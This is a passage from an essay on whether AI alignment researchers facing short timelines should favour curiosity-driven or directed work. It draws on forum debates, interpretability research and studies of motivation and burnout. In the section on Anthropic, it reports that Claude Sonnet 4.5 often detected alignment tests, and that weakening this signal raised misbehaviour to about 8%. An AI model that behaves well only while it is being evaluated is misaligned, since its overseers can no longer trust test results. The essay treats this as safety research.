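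Several readers questioned Salamon's link between hobbies and safety. The commenter steven0461 asked how an hour spent on Egyptology or repairing motorcycles could be more useful, at the margin, than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. Ben Pace doubted that most of daily life builds general abilities, since much of it just makes people happy for a while or raises their standing among friends. These are good objections. Not knowing what will help is a reason for a *field* to include people with varied knowledge, but it doesn't show that any particular hobby is worth the time. TekhneMakre gave a better example of useful detachment. In some software projects, more programming achieves nothing because the programmers have the wrong theory of what the program should do, as if they were teaching a computer to add by writing a separate rule for each sum, such as 5 + 8. Even under time pressure,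 they may still do best to stop and think.

Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, liked the post but objected to treating AI as separate from ordinary life. He argued that parents who save for their children's education should also care whether AI kills the children before they are old enough for college. He added that many people need nearly the opposite advice, because they ask too little of themselves and could do harder things without breaking. Salamon agreed that many people underestimate what they can do, but suspected that they were often the same people who burn themselves out. She also described how her own sacrifice had affected her. Around 2016 she had wanted a child but decided to wait, partly because of short timelines, and after a while she found it hard to care about anything.

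### Sixty hours or thirty-five

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made the strongest case for accepting some burnout, though he said he was very unsure of it. He suggested that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. It might be best for such a person to try 60, even at the risk of burning out and leaving alignment for good, especially if work done now is worth much more than work done later. That could be the case if, for example, many more people are about to join the field.

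How much burnout matters depends on the deadline. Over three years, someone who works 35 hours a week puts in as many hours as someone who works 60 and quits for good after 21 months. With three years left, burning out in the second half of the period therefore loses few hours or none compared with working 35 hours a week throughout, but burning out that early in a thirty-year career would be a disaster.

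Salamon accepted that Shlegeris would be right, and that working 60 hours a week would probably beat 35, if only one engineering project could affect the outcome and a person's work on it would matter for only a year or two. She thought the actual situation was different. Newcomers improve, so their greater skill in two years may offset the larger number of people in the field by then. No single project is most of what matters. The work is also confusing enough to need people who notice when a project has stopped making sense, which she expected more often from those averaging 35 hours. In 2009 she had told herself that she needed to work hard for only five years, or perhaps ten, and could cut corners because the field would hardly need her afterwards. Thirteen years later she still thought her part was not negligible.

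Shlegeris replied that he agreed with much of this. Another commenter, Nisan, suggested trying many jobs to see whether there is one a person can do for 60 hours a week without harm, which seems wiser than choosing the hours first. But neither Shlegeris nor Salamon offered data on how useful a researcher's sixtieth hour of work in a week is, and their disagreement depends heavily on that.

### Two weeks to find a signal

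The dispute about topics is clearest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues explained that they had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely but now wanted to work on whatever would most help powerful AI go well. Nanda began a talk from the following day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, with case studies that had influenced the decision.

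Their method relies on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test directly yet. For instance, researchers can't yet check whether a future system will behave well only while people are testing it, but they can take a current model that recognises tests and see whether they can stop it from acting differently during tests. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the goal.

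The team calls curiosity a double-edged sword. It produces insights, but a satisfying result may be false or unimportant, and researchers easily get absorbed in problems that lead nowhere. The team therefore recommends the following for exploratory projects:

1. Start with something that resembles future systems in important ways, such as a deployed model that deceives people, and not with a tiny or artificial model.
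2. Time-box the exploration, which means deciding in advance how long it may run. Within that period, follow curiosity freely, but stop every few days to ask what the main idea is.
3. At the end, look for a proxy task that tests the insight. A prediction that a certain change to the model will have a certain effect is enough, and the researchers may think of it afterwards.
4. If there isn't one, move on. Anyone who wants to continue should time-box the extension too, and extend only once.

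The team aims to know within two weeks whether a direction shows promise, and calls this target ambitious. In the invented example, exploring for two weeks would mean giving up about 0.03 units of directed work, compared with 0.8 for a year, so even somebody with very short timelines could make several attempts. This works only if two weeks is long enough to tell a good exploration from a bad one. Feynman's rewriting of electrodynamics would not have shown promise for years.

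In one of the team's examples of the method working, two researchers it supervised compared an ordinary language model with a version given extra training in reasoning. They found that the two models differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. The ordinary model could continue quite well once given the "Wait", which suggested that it could already reconsider but was bad at picking when to do so. The researchers tested this idea by using the reasoning model to determine when the ordinary one should go back, and recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

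The cautionary case is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. A model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for one idea that a person can recognise. The team judged progress by how closely the rewritten version matched the original and how few entries it used. These scores improved, but nobody could say what they meant for safety. The team learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had expected detectors built on the dictionary entries to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. The tool was good at discovering things nobody was looking for, such as signs inside a model of whether it can recall facts about a person or place.

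This case is weaker evidence against curiosity than the team implies. The researchers had a clear purpose and a number to improve, but it was the wrong number. A directed project with a deadline can fail in the same way, and its researchers may be slower to notice because they are busy improving the score. The case is a good argument for testing ideas against something outside the research, whatever led the researchers to them.

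Google DeepMind's reasons also depend only partly on short timelines. The team thinks powerful AI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it especially values work that would be useful by then. This kind of adjustment raised the threshold to 57% in the invented example. But the team wants work to be useful within about ten years regardless of timelines, and says quick feedback would matter even if powerful AI were twenty years away, because researchers fool themselves easily.

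### A looser approach at Anthropic

The same post describes a team that explores more freely and does well, a group of five led by Jack Lindsey at the AI company Anthropic. They pick an interesting question or behaviour and try things until they understand it. They often leave objective tasks until the end, and Lindsey finds such tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then. One project he supervised began with the question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a pattern in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They needed to find this pattern before they could ask whether strengthening it would make the model harder to misuse.

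Lindsey's group also did the work that Google DeepMind uses as its opening example of the pragmatic approach. Anthropic's alignment tests had found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model could often detect that it was being tested. When the group weakened the model's internal signal of being in a test, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This is the best example in favour of proxy tasks, and it began with somebody's curiosity about what would happen if they made the model mistake a test for real use. However, the model was one that Anthropic was about to release.

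Nanda's team attributes Lindsey's success to good taste and early access to new models, in which almost anybody who looks will find something. The team doubts that many readers have these advantages. This account is plausible, but nobody has counted how many similarly open-ended explorations at Anthropic or elsewhere came to nothing. For a newcomer with neither advantage, setting a time limit on exploration seems safer.

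### Breakthroughs and small steps

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objected in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. He expected talk of impact, comparative advantage and ten-year payoffs to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and then considering only plans that would succeed within ten years.

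Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's work on AI safety, answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risk. Ngo then withdrew his word "marginalist" because it had mixed up two complaints, one about work that aims mostly at persuading politicians and the other about engineering that makes models safer without explaining anything fundamental about intelligence. He also denied believing that everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles, but he thought a contribution has to aim at something principled to be reliably good. Shah still thought engineering was the better general bet, and noted that by Ngo's definition it included much of what most people call science.

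People remember Newton and Darwin, like Feynman, because they succeeded, which weakens all three as evidence. Their examples show that demanding a practical justification in advance would have ruled out some of the best science ever done. But the deadline argument depends on how often and how soon research without such a justification succeeds, which these examples don't show.

Google DeepMind's team agrees with Ngo more than the exchange suggests. It thinks the most important discoveries might come from undirected work and wants part of the field to do it, though its members disagree about how much there should be. But it expects such work to be over-represented because researchers enjoy it, so it thinks the next person to join the field should probably favor directed work. The team admits that it finds the actual proportions hard to judge. Its argument depends on those proportions, and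 would favor undirected work in a field where everybody was chasing quick results.

Another commenter agreed with Ngo that curiosity drives important science, but was reluctant to encourage it even among safety researchers. The commenter argued that curiosity had also driven most of the progress in AI until the last few years, when money and power took over, and so had helped to create the danger. Ngo replied that early AI researchers were trying to understand thought, and that the field put this aside when it began training ever larger networks to get better scores. He admitted that it was easy to make history fit his theory.

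Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, put much of the blame on reasoning about impact. Safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had helped turn language models into useful chatbots, and had justified this as good for safety. Ngo recalled the leader of WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a model look things up online, arguing that it would make models more honest. He understood that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code. He argued that the future could go so many ways that a person who badly wants to have an impact can find a story in which almost any project helps. He recommended topics that reward deep investigation over those that seem useful only at the margin, and advised people to panic less about short timelines.

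The commenter and Ngo may each be right about a different period. If so, neither curiosity nor concern about impact keeps a researcher from speeding up dangerous AI.

### Galileo's reasons for looking up

At a workshop in December 2025, the organisers asked the interpretability researcher David Bau for an opinion on Nanda's post. Bau answered in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025) with the history of Venetian glass. In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, a practical invention that let people with poor sight keep working. Nine years later Galileo built a telescope and showed the Venetian Senate ships that were still hours away, and the senators doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, in Bau's telling just out of curiosity, and found the moons of Jupiter.

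Two of the three aims of Bau's laboratory are practical: to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, and to help people go on understanding the world, which he considers the most important aim. His defence of curiosity is about the third, which is to find out what thinking is, now that there is a second example of it to study.

A reader called Davi liked the message but not the picture of idle curiosity. Davi argued that Galileo had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time, and looked at the sky because he hoped it would help answer them. Bau agreed, said he did not mean that people should spend all their days on idle musings, and edited the text to explain Galileo's interest in whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

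The same correction applies to the story of the plate if Gleick is right that Feynman noticed it because spin was already on his mind. Galileo's case also suits people in a hurry, because he had already built a good telescope for other reasons and looking took little extra effort.

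## What studies of motivation and time pressure found

Galileo and Feynman are famous because their curiosity led to discoveries, and the readers who praised play under Benson-Tilsen's essay chose to comment, so neither group is a representative sample. Psychologists and economists have studied larger groups that include people whose ideas failed. None of these studies compared alignment researchers guided by their interests with those guided by the deadline, so each tests only part of the claim that interest produces better research than pressure.

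### Pressure from day to day

The most detailed evidence on time pressure comes from work diaries. *Creativity Under the Gun* (Amabile, Hadley and Kramer, 2002) describes a study of 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven American companies. Senior managers had named these teams as needing creativity for their projects. Every working day until their project ended, the employees received a short questionnaire by email, in which they rated the day's time pressure from one to seven and described one event that stood out. They returned 9,134 questionnaires, 75% of those sent, and the researchers searched the descriptions for signs of creative thinking.

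Signs of creative thinking were rare at any level of pressure, appearing in only about 5% of the entries. On days that people rated seven for time pressure, they were 45% less likely to think creatively than on other days, a fall from a little over 5% of days to about 3%. More pressure on one day went with less creative thinking on that day and the next two, and people who felt rushed in the first week of a project thought less creatively throughout its first half. Yet they generally believed they had been *more* creative under pressure.

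On some high-pressure days people did think creatively, and the researchers read a sample of 100 entries from those days to find out why. These people had usually managed to concentrate on one activity for much of the day, often because they or their managers had kept interruptions away. If they worked with anyone, it was more often one colleague than a group. They also understood why the work was urgent and felt they were on a mission. In Quartz's *Arbitrary deadlines are the enemy of creativity, according to Harvard research*, Amabile gave examples of good reasons for urgency, such as a competitor about to launch the same product or, in some cases, a "desperate societal need".

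Alignment researchers with short timelines believe there is such a need, but to fit the exception they would also have to concentrate, as the theorists at Los Alamos could. Luisa Rodriguez, who hosted a 2026 podcast from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, had talked to therapists whose clients work on catastrophic risks. Some of these clients live in a constant low-grade state of emergency and compulsively check the news, so their days sound more like the distracted ones in the diaries.

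Amabile and colleagues warned that their patterns did not establish causation. A project in trouble could put people under pressure and also leave them with few ideas. Someone who describes only one event a day may write about a crisis and leave out an idea they had that day. The researchers also counted "focused concentration" as a form of creative thinking, so it is unsurprising that they found it on creative days.

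Later work suggests that time pressure can both lower and raise creativity. In *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity*, Yu and Wang (2022) followed 342 pairs of employees and supervisors over three points in time, and the supervisors rated creativity. Time pressure was associated with lower creativity through burnout and higher creativity through job crafting, in which employees reshape their own tasks. If that is right, a deadline may do less harm to people who are free to rearrange their work.

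### Enjoyment and the quality of work

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when people do something for its own sake. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, pooled 183 samples, totaling 212,468 people, from schools, workplaces and physical activities such as sport. After a correction for unreliable measurements, the correlation between intrinsic motivation and performance was .26 overall, .35 in studies that measured quality (for example, how creative a piece of work was) and .26 in those that measured quantity.

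These are moderate correlations. If both motivation and quality follow bell curves, a correlation of .35 means that the more motivated of two randomly chosen people does the better work about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

The researchers then combined their results with an earlier meta-analysis of financial incentives, to see how well each predicts performance when the other stays fixed. A larger weight in the table means a stronger prediction:

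| Measure of performance | Weight of intrinsic motivation | Weight of incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | .35 | .06 |
| Quantity | .24 | .33 |
| All measures together | .29 | .29 |

Since one good alignment result is worth more than many poor ones, the first row seems to favour curiosity. However, only five of the studies tried to change anybody's motivation. The rest only measured motivation and performance, and people also come to enjoy what they are good at. Cerasoli and colleagues accepted that motivation and performance probably influence each other to some degree. About 93% of the people were in the school samples, although the 42 workplace samples gave a similar correlation of .34.

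A bigger problem is that the table compares enjoyment with pay, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares were worried about dread and guilt. The meta-analysis also combined several measures of intrinsic motivation. Some measured enjoyment of a task, while others measured how far people acted for their own reasons instead of under outside pressure. Someone who finds safety tests dull but cares a great deal about the result could score low on the first kind and fairly high on the second. So the correlation supports letting people do work they believe in at least as much as it supports letting them play.

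### Ideas away from the desk

The case for play also rests on the claim that good ideas come when people stop trying. In *When the Muses Strike*, Gable, Hopper and Schooler (2019) asked physicists and professional writers every evening for their most important creative idea of the day, if any, and what they had been doing and thinking about when it came. The first study followed 98 people for two weeks, and the second followed 87 for one week. The researchers attributed an idea to mind wandering only if the person was both doing something unrelated to work and thinking about something other than the problem.

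About a fifth of the ideas met both conditions, 19.9% in the first study and 19.2% in the second. People rated these ideas about as creative and important as the ones they had while working, both on the same day and three or six months later. In the first study, 26.2% of the ideas about stalled problems came during mind wandering, compared with 13.9% of the ideas about problems that were going well. The gap was similar in the second study.

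The researchers concluded that physicists and writers alike had roughly 20% of their ideas while mind wandering, but their own figures show that the share for physicists must be lower. In the second study, physicists had 12.3% of their ideas while doing something unrelated to work, so mind wandering can account for at most that share. The limit in the first study was 18.8%. The studies also did not measure how people divided their time. Most people spend more than a fifth of their waking hours away from work, so mind wandering may well produce fewer ideas per hour than working does, as the researchers acknowledged.

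The study also bears on the advice in *Spinning Plates* to trust a feeling of interest. People at first rated ideas that came with a sudden "aha" as more important than their other ideas, by about 1 point out of 7 in the first study and 0.7 in the second. By the follow-up, ratings of the "aha" ideas had dropped about 0.75 points more than ratings of the others in both studies, which cancels most or all of the advantage. Excitement about a new idea isn't quite the same as a lasting interest in a subject, but people who rely on either should probably check it again a few months later.

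Some experimental evidence supports taking breaks. In *Inspired by distraction*, Baird, Smallwood, Mrazek and colleagues (2012) had people list new uses for everyday objects, a test called the Unusual Uses Task. Those who did an undemanding task during a break improved substantially more than those who did a demanding one, rested or had no break. Jonathan Schooler co-wrote both this paper and the study of physicists, so the two are not fully independent. The Unusual Uses Task is also very different from doing research.

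This is evidence for putting a problem aside when stuck. It is weaker evidence for taking up a different problem, as Feynman did with the plate, because the physicists and writers reported ideas about their professional work. They also had about four-fifths of those ideas while they were working or absorbed in the problem.

### Burnout among people who work on AI risk

The same 80,000 Hours podcast described a survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website ClearerThinking. The survey covered people who work on AI, other existential risks, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Of these, 59% reported some burnout, 56% guilt and 68% trouble switching off from work. Such difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, according to 52%, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few appeared to have clinical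 depression or an anxiety disorder.

Greenberg reported how many people answered but not how many were invited, so the response rate is unknown. People who are struggling may have been more eager to take part. A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem seem...*, acknowledged this self-selection, and its author had not checked whether AI safety workers answered differently from other respondents.

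Even if the percentages are right, they don't show that fear of AI is to blame. One commenter compared them with figures for early-career academics, gathered with the help of an AI model, and found the two broadly similar. In one international survey, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Another commenter objected that academia has too many PhDs and too few secure jobs, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. The reply was that AI safety has insecure jobs too. Many newcomers take fellowships lasting nine to twelve weeks or three to five months, then have to apply for the next one.

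If researchers' burnout comes mainly from insecure jobs, a longer contract will help them more than permission to play.

The survey also didn't compare what guilty and contented people produce. Greenberg described guilt as "dirty fuel", a term he took from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. He thought it often works but does a lot of psychological harm and may lead to burnout. That fits Strohl's account, but Greenberg offered no measurements. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that believing the stakes are enormous makes people anxious but also leads them to change careers and work hard. A simple comparison of anxious and calm researchers would therefore mix the harm done by anxiety with the extra effort that came from the same belief.

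### Grants that tolerate failure

The best evidence about job security and freedom in research comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder that tolerates early failure, with scientists on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder of medical research. NIH grants had short review cycles and results specified in advance, and a scientist whose project failed would struggle to renew the grant.

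HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so comparing its investigators with the average NIH grantee would mostly show that HHMI picks well. To address this, the economists first estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from their record so far, and gave more weight to the NIH scientists whose records most resembled those of the appointees (propensity-score weighting). They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments (difference-in-differences). Suppose, hypothetically, that the HHMI group went from two major papers a year to four while the weighted NIH group went from two to three. The method would credit HHMI with one extra paper a year, because the other would probably have come anyway, as it did in the NIH group.

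Azoulay and colleagues found that the HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. The investigators also changed research direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new questions.

This study is the most relevant because its subjects were scientists doing research over many years. But HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and its selectors may have seen promise that does not show up in a publication record. An appointment also brings prestige, not only freedom and patience, and the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Everyone in the study had already done well, so the result may not hold for newcomers, who have had less time to learn which questions are worth exploring.

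Many alignment fellowships are even shorter than an NIH grant. If the result carries over to alignment research, funders are best placed to act on it. They could offer promising researchers several years of support and not punish a failed first project. Individual researchers can't give themselves that security by deciding to be more playful.

### Applying the results to a short deadline

The diaries and the study of physicists and writers both provide evidence for the value of concentration. People had most of their ideas while absorbed in a problem, and they coped best with pressure when nobody interrupted them. This suggests that researchers should protect long stretches of work on an absorbing problem, whether they chose it because it was interesting or because it was urgent.

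In the diaries, people felt more creative on the days when the researchers found less creative thinking. If people misjudge themselves that badly, the physicists' and writers' ratings of their own ideas are weak evidence that the ideas they have while mind wandering are as good as their other ideas. Cerasoli and colleagues' results also give reason for caution about self-ratings. Intrinsic motivation had a correlation of .37 with performance when people rated themselves, but .26 when the measure came from another source.

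The diaries leave open the possibility that deadlines can work when people believe in the urgency, while the HHMI results support patience. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because NIH grants combined short deadlines with a penalty for failure. None of these studies tested a short deadline without a penalty, such as a two-week time box.

None of them measured the right length of time either. The diaries covered projects that lasted weeks or months. The HHMI study followed 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 for at least eleven years, until 2006, according to a news report reprinted in Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009). A researcher who expects powerful AI in four years needs to know how much of the benefit would arrive by then. They also need to know the effect on total useful output, because Amabile and colleagues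 thought that time pressure may get more work done even as it reduces creative thinking. By Salamon's reasoning, that is a better trade for people who already know what will help.

Alignment organisations could run a better test. MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety researchers, recently accepted 4–7% of applicants, according to a commenter on the forum post. A programme like that could use a lottery to offer some of its fellows longer funding or free weeks. Two years later, experts who don't know which fellows won the lottery could judge everyone's work.
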